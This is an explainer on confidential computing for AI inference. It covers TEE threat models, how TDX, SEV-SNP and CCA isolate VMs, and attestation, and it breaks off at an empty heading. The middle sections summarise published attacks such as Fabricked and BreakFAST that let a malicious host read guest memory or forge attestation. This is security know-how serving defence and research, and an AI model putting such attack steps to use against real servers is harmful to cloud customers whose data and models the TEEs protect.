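# Trusted execution environments for AI: isolation, attestation, attacks and cost

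## Trusted execution environments and their threat model

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware protects from the machine's operator, the organisation that owns or runs the physical server. Software outside the TEE, including the operating system, should be unable to read or alter what is inside. The processor can also issue a signed statement of which program the TEE contains. Cloud companies and AI developers use TEEs to process data that belongs to others, a practice called confidential computing.

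TEEs are needed because ordinary encryption does not protect data during computation. A company can encrypt the files on its disks and the messages on its network, but an ordinary server must decrypt the data to compute with it. Large language models have this problem. A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed and that determine its answers. To run the model, which engineers call inference, a server loads the weights into memory, splits the user's prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the reply one token at a time. The prompt, reply and weights remain unencrypted in memory throughout, so whoever controls the server can copy them. Homomorphic encryption and other cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) calls these methods expensive and esoteric,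 and presents TEEs as the general-purpose alternative.

### Who distrusts whom

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a language model that a start-up trained and runs on servers rented from a cloud company. The hospital is the user, the start-up is the model owner, and the cloud company is the operator. A fourth party, the chip maker, makes the hardware that provides the protection, though it may have no contract with the hospital.

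The hospital fears that the cloud company's staff, or an intruder in their systems, will read the records. It may also suspect the start-up of keeping the prompts, or of answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The start-up fears that someone will copy its weights, because anyone with a copy has the product. The cloud company worries that a customer's software, which it cannot inspect, might take control of the machine and keep it. Anyone who extracts a signing key from one of the chip maker's processors can issue false statements about hardware under the chip maker's authority.

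Schneier describes TEEs as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. Intel starts its white paper on Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), its technology for protecting virtual machines, from much the same premise. It notes that in a typical installation, the platform's owner has full access to everything the platform processes.

The separation is less clear when one company has two roles. If the start-up owns its servers, the TEE has to protect the hospital from the same company that wrote the software inside the TEE. Hardware can keep the start-up's administrators out of the memory, but it cannot stop the program from sending prompts elsewhere if the start-up wrote it to do so. The hospital therefore needs to know which program is running and what it does, and isolation alone does not provide that information.

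### The building blocks

Cloud servers usually run software from several customers at once. A virtual machine (VM) is a software imitation of a complete computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor is the program that creates VMs on a physical server, gives each a share of processor time and memory, and keeps them apart. It is part of the host, the software that runs the physical server beneath the VMs. On an ordinary server the hypervisor can read the memory of every VM, so each customer has to trust the hypervisor and its administrators.

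The signed statement relies on standard cryptography. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing one bit of the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash, so comparing hashes shows whether a program is the expected one. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. In a certificate chain, each certificate confirms the key that signed the next, starting from a key that the person checking already trusts, which for a TEE is the chip maker's key.

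### From enclaves to GPUs

Server TEEs are either enclaves, which hold part of one application, or confidential VMs, which hold a whole virtual machine. The choice affects the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. With an enclave, a programmer has to divide the application but can leave the operating system outside the trusted computing base. A confidential VM runs existing software with few changes, but its trusted computing base includes the entire guest operating system.

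Intel released the first widely available enclave technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2015. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas) describes its aim as integrity and confidentiality on a computer where all the privileged software, including the kernel and hypervisor, may be malicious. SGX began on personal computers, and Intel then extended it to single-socket servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) recounts its extension to larger servers after cloud providers had begun to build services on it. AMD instead designed its technology to protect whole virtual machines (VMs). Its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) of 2016 gave each VM its own memory encryption key, and SEV-ES added encryption of the processor's registers in 2017. AMD (2020) then described SEV-SNP, which adds protection against tampering with memory.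 *SEV-SNP Overview* (Singh) dates the first processors with SEV-SNP to 2021. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), announced in 2021, and Intel's TDX, which reached servers in 2023, also protect whole VMs.

Nvidia added confidential computing to its GPUs with the H100 in 2022. This matters for AI because large models run on GPUs, and a TEE that covers only the CPU leaves the weights exposed on the GPU. Intel's *Confidential Computing*, a white paper that also promotes the company's products, recommends a CPU TEE alone for small models and for the databases that supply a model with documents. For workloads that need an accelerator, it proposes a protected channel between the CPU TEE and the accelerator.

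### What the vendors promise

TEE vendors offer confidentiality, integrity and attestation. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the TEE can read its code and data while it runs. Integrity means that nobody outside can change them unnoticed. Under AMD's more precise definition of integrity, a VM that reads a private page of memory must get either the value it last wrote there or an error, even if the hypervisor has since moved the page to disk or the whole VM to another server.

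Attestation lets an outsider learn what software is running. When the software is loaded, the hardware records a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement, and signs an attestation report that contains the measurement. The user, or a program acting for the user, compares the measurement with the expected one before sending any secret.

Neither AMD nor Intel guarantees availability to the customer. AMD protects the cloud company by guaranteeing that the hypervisor can always regain control of the machine and can terminate a guest without its consent. But the guest has no guaranteed minimum running time, and a malicious hypervisor may never start it. Intel likewise excludes denial of service by the host from the objectives of TDX.

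A TEE also does not fix flaws in the program inside it. AMD treats the VM as fully trusted and makes it responsible for its own interfaces. An attestation report can show that a server runs a certain version of an inference program, but that version may still contain a flaw that lets an attacker on the network read other users' prompts. Data that leaves the TEE needs separate protection. SEV covers only data in use, so AMD recommends full disk encryption alongside it. A service that writes its prompts to an unencrypted log exposes them, even if the processor protects them in memory. AMD also cautions that every description in its white paper is a goal and not a guarantee of performance.

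### Four kinds of adversary

Whether a TEE is secure depends on the attacker, and attackers differ mainly in what they can access. Another tenant who rents a VM on the same server can run programs there but has no special privileges. Malicious host software is far more powerful because it assigns the victim's memory, decides when the victim runs and can interrupt it at will. An intruder or one of the operator's administrators may control this software. A person with physical access can remove memory modules or insert an interposer, a device between the processor and a memory module that observes or alters their traffic. The chip maker designs the circuits, writes the firmware and controls the keys at the root of the certificate chain, and its suppliers also handle the parts.

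The operator can attack through the host software or through its staff in the server room, so it is not listed as a separate class of attacker. AMD and Intel treat these two routes very differently in the published scope of their confidential VMs.

| Adversary and method | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant reading or altering memory | In scope | In scope |
| Host software reading or altering memory | In scope | In scope |
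| Tenant or host observing caches and timing | Mostly the software developer's task | Mostly the software developer's task |
| Physical access, reading memory chips offline | In scope | In scope |
| Physical access, interposer on the running machine | Out of scope | Out of scope, though Intel's papers vary |
| Chip maker or its supply chain | Trusted | Trusted |

Both companies now treat host software as potentially malicious, but AMD's position changed over time. For SEV and SEV-ES, AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that is not malicious but may contain exploitable bugs. For SEV-SNP, it assumes that the hypervisor, the firmware that boots the host, the device drivers and the other VMs are all malicious and may work together. An attack shown to work against the older SEV therefore may not work against SEV-SNP. Intel's white paper includes data-centre administrators, developers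 and technicians among its software adversaries, as long as they use only software, and assumes that they can manipulate page tables and inject interrupts.

Side channels are indirect signals, such as timing or cache use, from which an attacker can infer secrets. Programs on one processor share its caches, which are small stores of recently used data. An attacker can fill a cache with data, let the victim run, and then time its own accesses to find out which entries the victim displaced. This shows which addresses the victim used, which can reveal a secret if the addresses depend on it. AMD states that its hardware does not specifically prevent such attacks on processor data structures, although SEV-SNP offers optional protection against some attacks on branch prediction. AMD also does not aim to prevent fingerprinting, in which an observer works out what code a VM is running, because it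 considers the data usually more sensitive than the code.

Both companies maintained this position when researchers showed in 2026 how a malicious host could trace the memory accesses of a TDX guest. Intel replied in its notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that developers can mitigate the leak in software inside the TEE by following its guidance. AMD, in its own notice of the same name, classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and recommends constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secrets. A security review of TDX 1.5 that Google hosts also left out memory access patterns, "despite the known risk". The companies' advice suits a cryptographic library, which is a small body of code written by specialists, but it is much harder to follow in an inference server, where a great deal of general-purpose software handles the prompt.

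Both companies claim protection against cold boot attacks, in which someone removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, because the chips hold only ciphertext. But in a 2020 white paper, AMD put attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope, describing them as very complex and as requiring considerable local access and resources. AMD still listed the paper among its current SEV documents in 2026.

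Intel has been less consistent. In its TDX white paper, it names a "hardware adversary", such as a cloud technician who hooks into the memory bus, and claims some defence against the capture and modification of memory contents, but not against replay (putting back old contents). Kodalapura, a security researcher at Intel, lists protection against "memory probing" among the objectives of TDX. After two academic teams used interposers against SGX, Intel (2025) said that such attacks were outside the boundary of its memory encryption and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. Intel (2026) gives the clearest account in a table covering both SGX and TDX. It claims confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against software attacks. Against physical attackers, it claims partial confidentiality, no replay protection, and either partial or no integrity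 protection, depending on the encryption mode. The partial confidentiality holds only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, and not while the data is changing.

A vendor may still release mitigations for an attack outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such attack, which requires physical access, and AMD released mitigations for it in December 2025. AMD planned none for the attack on DDR5, the newest server memory, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

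A TEE gives no protection against the chip maker. According to an earlier edition of Intel's white paper, a TDX guest has to trust the processor, the TDX module (Intel's software that manages confidential VMs), other code that Intel signs, and the enclave that signs attestation reports. The guest therefore relies on Intel's competence as well as its honesty. Kodalapura reports that five internal hackathons on TDX found 76 vulnerabilities, which Intel mitigated in the first server generation with TDX and in later ones. Intel publishes the TDX module's source code, so outsiders can look for more vulnerabilities there, but they have no comparable way to inspect the chip itself.

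### What this leaves of distrusting the operator

Many customers adopt TEEs so that they need not trust the operator, who has the easiest access to the machines. Schneier therefore objects to the chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks, saying that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that TEEs should address. An Ars Technica article of October 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found that none of the three large vendors makes the exclusion prominent. It also found that all three present TEEs as suitable for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. The article reported that more than a dozen other organisations had given confusing, misleading or false public assurances about TEEs.

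Rob Stubbs, commenting under Schneier's post, defended the exclusion of physical attacks on engineering grounds. He argued that a processor can hardly protect an entire system from every physical threat, which takes tamper-resistant hardware of the kind banks use for their keys, and that the main benefits of a TEE are keeping out malicious code and providing attestation. He seems right about what a processor can do, but this is little help to a customer who bought the product to avoid having to trust the operator. AMD's reason for the exclusion has also become less convincing. Schneier describes a 2025 attack as cheap and simple. It takes three minutes, a small piece of hardware inserted between a memory module and its slot, and control of the operating system's kernel. Getting control of the kernel is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but an operator already has it.

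TEEs protect against less than vendors usually claim. Side channels aside, they protect a workload from other tenants, network intruders and administrators who work only through software, but not from people with physical access to the hardware. A hospital that mainly fears a data breach at its cloud provider therefore gains a great deal, while one that fears the provider itself gains much less and has to consider who controls physical access to the servers. Intel advises those who rely on a TEE to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. In December 2025 it published a specification for Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let a remote party establish who physically controls a server. The customer must still decide whether to trust that operator's physical security and staff.

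## Isolating a virtual machine from its host

The processor has to check every access to a confidential VM's memory to keep out an administrator who works only through software. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables. These tables map memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 KiB each. In a VM the processor translates twice. The guest operating system's tables translate the program's virtual address into a guest physical address, and a second set of tables translates that into a physical address on the server. On an ordinary server the hypervisor writes the second set, so it can find and read any page of the guest's memory or put a different page in its place.

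Encryption stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's memory directly, but not from substituting one page for another. The first version of SEV encrypted the guest's memory but left the hypervisor in full control of the second set of page tables, which map the guest's physical addresses to the host's. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes how researchers extracted the full memory of such a VM by remapping its pages. TDX and SEV-SNP therefore also record which VM owns each page.

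### Intel TDX

TDX transfers control of the second set of page tables from the hypervisor to the TDX module, Intel's software for managing confidential VMs. The module keeps a secure page table for each confidential VM, and no other software can edit that table. The module runs on the main processor cores in a special mode, in a range of memory that no other software can access. A loader, also signed by Intel, checks Intel's signature on the module before installing it.

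To give the guest a page, the hypervisor must call the module, which checks that no other confidential VM owns the page and enters it in the guest's secure table. The guest must then accept the page before using it. If the hypervisor removes a page and supplies another at the same address, the guest must accept the new page before reading it, so the substitution cannot go unnoticed.

On each access to private memory, the processor translates the address using the guest's own page tables and then the secure table. It attaches the VM's key identifier, a number in the upper bits of the physical address, which the memory controller uses to select the VM's encryption key. Ordinary host software cannot use the identifiers reserved for confidential VMs. If the hypervisor reads a guest's page under its own identifier, it gets a fixed value rather than the ciphertext. If it overwrites the page, the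 guest's next read of that page causes an error.

A guest also needs to share some memory with the host to exchange network packets and disk blocks. One bit of the guest physical address marks these shared pages, and the processor translates their addresses using the hypervisor's ordinary page tables. The guest has to encrypt any data it puts in shared pages.

### AMD SEV-SNP

SEV-SNP leaves the second set of tables with the hypervisor but checks the result against the reverse map table (RMP), a table in main memory that records each page's owner and the guest physical address at which the page belongs. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, explains that the processor looks up the page in the RMP after the translation. It verifies that the running VM owns the page and that the guest physical address matches the entry. If either test fails, the processor raises a fault and denies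 access.

The processor also checks the hypervisor's writes against the RMP, but normally not its reads, which return ciphertext. Newer processors have an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from seeing this ciphertext. Devices such as network cards can access memory without going through the processor cores, so a separate unit, the IOMMU, checks their accesses against the RMP and restricts them to the hypervisor's own pages.

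A small co-processor on the same chip, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), manages all this with firmware that AMD signs. The PSP fills in the RMP when the server enables SEV-SNP, gives the memory controller a key for each VM, measures each VM at launch and signs its attestation reports. It keeps a VM's measurement and policy, including whether the owner allows debugging, in a page of main memory called the guest context page.

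The PSP encrypts the guest context page, but Schlüter and colleagues found that the page has no integrity check of its own, so only the RMP prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it. The RMP also has to protect itself, through entries that cover the memory where it is stored, so a host that controls those entries also controls the rest of the table.

### Arm CCA

Arm's design, CCA, is closer to Intel's. A table records whether each memory page belongs to the ordinary world or to the "realm" world of confidential VMs, and the hardware checks it on every access. Firmware at the processor's highest privilege level maintains the table. A separate program, the Realm Management Monitor, edits each confidential VM's page tables, much as the TDX module does. According to Schlüter and colleagues, public documents indicate that the whole boot chain will need signatures, which would keep malicious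 code out of early boot. However, companies that build Arm chips may add their own co-processors. Giersfeld and colleagues could not tell whether these might compromise CCA, because they found no CCA processor on sale to test.

### What the host still controls

The host still schedules a confidential VM, so it can pause the VM at a chosen moment. With the research tool SEV-Step, it can advance an SEV-SNP guest one instruction at a time. The host also supplies the guest's virtual disks and network cards and delivers its interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop its current work and run a handler.

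The operator also controls the boot firmware (UEFI, often called the BIOS), which configures the server before the operating system starts. Neither Intel nor AMD trusts this firmware. Intel supplies signed code to check the configuration on each motherboard, while AMD lets the motherboard's firmware set much of the configuration and then has the PSP check it. Schlüter and colleagues installed modified boot firmware on an AMD server, and SEV-SNP still started normally. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their vendor, but SEV-SNP does not depend on that protection, and cloud companies often have boards made to their own designs.

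### Attacks through caches, interrupts and start-up

Researchers have turned most of these powers against SEV-SNP. In *CacheWarp* (2023), Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues used a privileged instruction to empty the processor's caches without saving their contents to memory. The guest lost any value it had just written and continued with the older one. By resetting a variable at the right moment, an attacker can reverse the result of a password check. AMD corrected this for the first SEV-SNP processors with new microcode, the updatable low-level code inside the processor. It offered no fix for SEV and SEV-ES, for which it had never promised integrity.

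*StackWarp*, a later attack by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, altered the guest's stack pointer, which holds the address of a program's temporary data. SecurityWeek reports that the team reconstructed an RSA-2048 private key, bypassed password checks and ran code in the guest's kernel. The attack requires simultaneous multithreading, in which two programs share a processor core.

Two attacks in 2024 injected interrupts into the guest. Heckler injected one that Linux treats as a request from a program to the kernel. The handler changed a register, and with good timing this let an attacker bypass the login check. Heckler worked on both TDX and SEV-SNP guests. WeSee injected the exception that an SEV-SNP guest normally uses to request services from the hypervisor, and the guest's handler then copied data to the host or accepted values from it. Linux developers fixed both problems in the guest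 kernel. They blocked the path that Heckler used, and they changed the handler that WeSee used so that it checks whether the interrupted instruction could have caused the exception. A customer whose VM runs a kernel without these fixes remains exposed, whatever firmware the server has.

*RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack on the RMP while the PSP is creating it. The table has to protect itself, but cannot until it is complete. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could write to it before then, which defeated all the guarantees of SEV-SNP on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three processor generations that support it. AMD published a bulletin on 13 October 2025, and Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists firmware updates for the affected processors.

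### Fabricked

Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, prevents the PSP from creating the table. AMD's server processors are made of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The network sends each request to either main memory or a device, because device control registers also have memory addresses. Before the main cores start, the PSP sets the routing rules for main memory and locks them. The boot firmware then sets the rules for devices and is supposed to ask the PSP to lock those too.

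Schlüter and colleagues found that the PSP never checked that this lock was in place, and that the network applies the device rules first to requests from the PSP, even those for main memory. It doesn't apply them to main-memory requests from the ordinary cores. A malicious host can therefore leave the rules unlocked and add one that covers the RMP's addresses but leads to no device. When the PSP initialises the RMP, the network discards its writes. The PSP reports success, but the RMP still contains whatever the host had put there, including the entries that should protect the RMP itself. The host then restores the routing, and the server runs normally with an RMP that the host can edit.

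The host can then access the guest's memory through SEV-SNP's debug mode, in which the PSP decrypts or encrypts guest memory at the hypervisor's request. The attestation report shows whether debugging is on, so the attacker waits until after attestation to alter the guest context page. That page is encrypted, so the attacker cannot choose its new contents, but changing the ciphertext scrambles the 16-byte block that holds the policy and turns the debug bit on with probability 1/2. The chance of needing more than *n* attempts is (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the expected number is two. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, with a maximum of 21 attempts. The guest could not detect the failed attempts.

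The host can also use the attack to forge a VM's measurement. It launches the VM the customer expects, copies its encrypted measurement, and later writes it over the measurement of a malicious VM. The forgery worked every time. A hospital's software would receive the expected measurement with a valid AMD signature and send patient records to a program the operator had chosen.

The attacker must control the hypervisor and the boot firmware, but does not need physical access, the ability to single-step the guest or a flaw in the guest's software. The team confirmed the attack on one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, and did not have a suitable motherboard to test Zen 3 or Zen 4. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products", but also lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series, which are Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors.

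AMD dates its server firmware fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and published the bulletin on 14 April 2026. The bulletin gives the minimum firmware version that should appear in an attestation report, so a customer can refuse an unpatched server. The delay before publication gives cloud providers time to install the fixes. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that providers therefore have to learn of such a flaw before their customers do, even though the threat model counts providers as possible attackers.

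### BreakFAST

BreakFAST, from the same group, makes the PSP write where the attacker wants. AMD's chip contains small internal units, such as the one that manages power, whose control registers appear at addresses the hypervisor can choose. The hypervisor can read these registers, but many of its writes have no effect. The chip ranks requests from level 0, the most trusted, to level 7. The hypervisor's requests have level 7, and the PSP's have level 0.

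Giersfeld and colleagues got around this with a dummy VM that allows debugging. They moved the registers of an internal unit to the address of one of the dummy's pages, then used the ordinary debug service to make the PSP write to that page. The PSP's checks passed because the dummy owned the page and permitted debugging, but the chip delivered the write to the internal unit with the PSP's privileges. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a privileged program uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

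The team then needed a useful unit to write to. They found by experiment that an undocumented one, FASTREG, opens a movable 1 MiB window onto the 4 GB address space of the chip's control network. They used that window to switch off the RMP checks in the IOMMU, which let any device write to protected memory. They then used an ordinary graphics card to alter a victim's guest context page, with the same two results as Fabricked.

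The debug method succeeded in all 100,000 trials, taking 2.04 attempts and 3.2 milliseconds on average. Replacing a measurement took 1.1 milliseconds and also never failed. Switching off the IOMMU checks, which is done once per boot, took about 133 milliseconds. The team demonstrated the attack on Zen 4 and Zen 5. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and one device that can access memory directly, whereas Fabricked also requires control of the boot firmware.

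In a May 2026 bulletin, AMD (2026) attributes BreakFAST to missing locks on the registers involved and rates the more serious of two flaws 8.5 out of 10 for severity. It warns that this flaw could let an attacker run code on the PSP, which is more than the researchers demonstrated. AMD lists only the less serious flaw for Zen 3. Server makers received the fixes on the same dates as the Fabricked fixes. In September 2026 AMD removed the attestation values from the bulletin, so customers can no longer use it to find which version number would show that a server has the BreakFAST fix.

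*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), one of two later attacks on the interconnect, changes a setting that keeps the PSP's view of memory consistent with the main cores' caches. The PSP then reads outdated data, and the caches later overwrite what the PSP has written. The attack requires only control of the hypervisor, and it succeeded every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

*Mior* (2026) again rerouted the PSP's requests, this time to an attacker-controlled device. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a graphics card because they believe that the PSP reads values back to check them, and the card could return the expected ones. All 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor succeeded, even with ciphertext hiding on. The researchers say that Mior is unrelated to the Fabricked flaw and its fix. In November 2026 AMD listed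 updated SEV firmware, but it did not plan to send server makers the platform firmware for Mior until December.

### The record of TDX

No comparable series of attacks on TDX has been published, but reviewers have found serious flaws in TDX. Google Project Zero (2023) examined the code of TDX 1.0 before release and confirmed ten vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed before selling processors with the feature. Intel rated the worst 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to SecurityWeek. That flaw was in the handling of interrupts as the processor left a privileged mode. It could have let an attacker run code in that mode and compromise every confidential VM on the machine.

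Microsoft's review covered TDX 1.5, which added features such as live migration, the transfer of a running VM to another server. The review examined 29 lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, according to Intel's report on it. Three of them broke the basic security guarantee of TDX by letting an attacker forge attestation data or take over the TDX module completely.

Google reviewed TDX again in 2025, with access to a working TDX server. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) led to fixes for five vulnerabilities. The most serious was a race condition in how a server imported a migrating VM. A malicious host could change the VM's attributes after the module checked them but before it used them, turning a migratable VM into a debuggable one. CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that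 the host could then read the VM's entire decrypted state, even after the VM had completed attestation. As in Fabricked, the customer approves a VM with debugging off, and the host turns it on afterwards.

Intel (2026) released the corrected module in February. Another advisory in August, also rated high, covered an authentication flaw in the module. In November, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

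In its 2026 platform security report, Intel says that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. Intel is an interested party, and the count also depends on how closely outsiders can examine the firmware. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel's interconnect, but its checks were proprietary and undocumented, so they turned to AMD, which had published manuals and source code. The absence of a known attack like Fabricked on TDX is therefore weak evidence that none is possible. Intel does have one structural advantage, which is that TDX does not rely on a separate co-processor as its root of trust, so Staleus cannot apply to it.

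### Repairs and design

AMD, Intel and the Linux developers have fixed most of these flaws without new hardware, but several of the fixes keep the design choice that made the attack possible.

| Attack | Repair | Underlying design choice |
|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | Processor microcode | Host may use privileged cache instructions |
| Heckler, WeSee | Guest's Linux kernel | Host delivers the guest's interrupts |
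| RMPocalypse | AMD firmware | Ownership table protects itself |
| Fabricked | AMD firmware, for a missing lock check | Untrusted firmware configures the interconnect |
| BreakFAST | AMD firmware, for missing register locks | PSP serves the host's requests with full privileges |
| TDX migration flaw | New TDX module | Host handles a running VM's state during transfer |

The TDX migration flaw is the clearest case of an ordinary programming error. The module used a value that could change after it was checked, and correcting the code removes the problem without changing how TDX works. The risk from interrupts, by contrast, is part of the design. A host has to deliver them to share a processor among its customers, so the guest's kernel must treat each one as possibly hostile.

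Fabricked and BreakFAST combine both kinds of flaw. A missing lock is a firmware error, but the researchers also trace the attacks to the chip sending the PSP's requests for main memory to devices instead. They could not determine whether this is a hardware bug, intended behaviour or a lost signal, so they could not say whether fixing it requires a new processor. Giersfeld and colleagues propose that the PSP give up its high privileges whenever it acts for the hypervisor, which may also need hardware changes.

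The ETH researchers' *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* attributes the attacks to a mismatch between an interconnect designed for performance and the needs of security. The evidence favours this explanation over a series of unrelated mistakes. Each of the four attacks used a different setting to interfere with the PSP's access to memory, and locking one setting did not protect the others. Giersfeld and colleagues add that public lists of the chip's internal units may be incomplete, so outsiders cannot check whether AMD has locked them all.

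## How a machine proves what it runs

A customer relies on the signed attestation report to find out what a rented server is running, because malicious software on the server could give any answer if asked directly. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the usual names for those involved. It calls the machine under examination the attester. The verifier checks the attester's report against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to send a secret.

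Suppose a start-up rents a confidential VM and wants its model weights decrypted only there. The VM is the attester. The start-up's key broker, a server that holds the key to the weights, is the relying party. The verifier can be a program on the same server or a service that another company runs.

### Measured boot

When the server powers on, the processor loads the chip maker's signed firmware and records its version. The operator's boot firmware and hypervisor start too, but they are outside the trusted computing base, so the attestation report does not cover them. When the hypervisor creates the VM, the processor hashes the VM's initial memory, which usually holds a small firmware program. That firmware hashes the kernel before starting it, and the kernel's start-up code hashes the configuration and the application. In this procedure, called measured boot, each stage has to hash the next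 before running it, because a malicious program could record a false hash of itself.

The hashes go into a register that software can extend but not set:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || joins the two values end to end. The register starts from a fixed value, so its final value depends on every component and their order. A malicious component can add entries after its own, but it cannot remove the entry that the previous stage made about it.

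A toy hash function shows the effect. It joins the old two-digit register value and the component's two-digit hash into a four-digit number, then returns the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the operator changes one line in a configuration file so that the inference program writes every prompt to an unencrypted log. The file's hash changes from 46 to 83.

| Component | Its hash | Register with approved file | Register with altered file |
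|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Kernel | 58 | 54 | 54 |
| Configuration file | 46 or 83 | 14 | 51 |
| Inference program | 25 | 67 | 81 |

The inference program is identical in both cases, but the register ends at 81 instead of 67. The operator could still cheat with such a weak function, because an inference program with the hash 11 would bring the register back to 67. TDX and SEV-SNP use SHA-384, whose 384-bit results make such a match impractical to find.

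TDX has one register for the measurement of the VM's initial contents and four that the guest can extend while it runs. SEV-SNP provides only the launch measurement, but the guest's owner can make it cover the kernel indirectly by putting the kernel's hash into the initial firmware image. Alternatively, the guest can use a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of the chip that stores boot measurements in ordinary computers.

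### Signing the report

The verifier also needs to know that a report is new. Otherwise the host could save a report from the original VM and present it again after replacing the software. To prevent this, the client chooses a random number (a nonce) and sends it to the VM. The hardware signs the nonce together with the measurements, so an old report contains the wrong nonce.

Signing on TDX takes two steps. According to a note in the Linux kernel's *virt* code, the processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check. An SGX enclave called the quoting enclave then checks the report and signs it with an attestation key, producing a quote that anyone can verify.

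A second enclave certifies the attestation key by signing it with the provisioning certification key. This key is unique to the processor or platform, and only enclaves signed by Intel can use it. The verifier follows the certificate chain from Intel's root certificate to the certificate for the provisioning certification key. It then uses that key to check the signature on the attestation key, and the attestation key to check the signature on the quote.

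TDX attestation depends on SGX, even though the customer's software does not run in an SGX enclave. Researchers with physical access have shown that anyone who extracts a provisioning certification key can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign quotes for a machine with no protection.

Intel is preparing to remove TDX's dependence on SGX for quotes. A patch to the kernel's *virt* code by Sathyanarayanan (2026) describes a move to DICE, an open standard in which each stage of booting adds evidence. Quotes become much larger because they include certificates from each stage. *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension*, a set of patches from June 2026, proposes letting the TDX module produce quotes itself. A machine without DICE can fall back to the SGX method (Fang 2026, *x86/virt/tdx*), so verifiers will probably have to handle both for some time.

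### AMD's versioned key

AMD's security co-processor, the PSP, signs reports directly with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), this key is unique to one chip running one combination of firmware versions. A root key for the product line certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. The chip's certificate lists the versions of the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode.

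The original SEV used one fixed key per chip. An attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract the key and then sign reports that claimed any version. For SEV-SNP, AMD ties the key to the version with a chain of hashes, which Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe in detail. For each firmware component the chip starts with a secret seed, *s*<sub>255</sub>, and computes

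*s*<sub>*v*−1</sub> = H(*s*<sub>*v*</sub>)

until it reaches the component's version number, *v*. Version 24 receives *s*<sub>24</sub>, the result of 231 hashes, and version 23 receives the result of one more. Version 24 can therefore compute the seed of version 23, but version 23 would have to reverse the hash function to get the seed of version 24. The chain for the first component starts from a root seed in the chip's fuses, and each later component's chain starts from the result of the one before.

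A verifier uses the firmware version to exclude servers with known flaws. In February 2025, AMD published a bulletin on a flaw, reported by Google researchers, that let a host administrator load malicious microcode. For the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), the fix raised the SEV firmware's version number to 24. A customer who requires version 24 or later will refuse an unpatched server, and a server running version 23 cannot compute the key that AMD certifies for version 24.

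Shen and Qin defeated this protection on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack requires control of the host software and the ability to rewrite the server's firmware storage, which many servers allow remotely through a management controller. They installed old firmware with a known flaw and used it to run their own code on the PSP. The chip blocked them from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but they could still change the fuses, which was enough to recover the seed. With the seed, they could compute the chip's key for every version and sign reports that listed the firmware as fully updated.

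AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first part of the attack as a legacy problem that the company mitigated in 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second part needed no action because it depends on the first. This reply does not address the customer's problem, because a hostile operator can put the old firmware back, and the customer relied on the version number in the report to detect that. The researchers tested only Milan, so a cautious customer could require a later generation.

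### What the verifier checks

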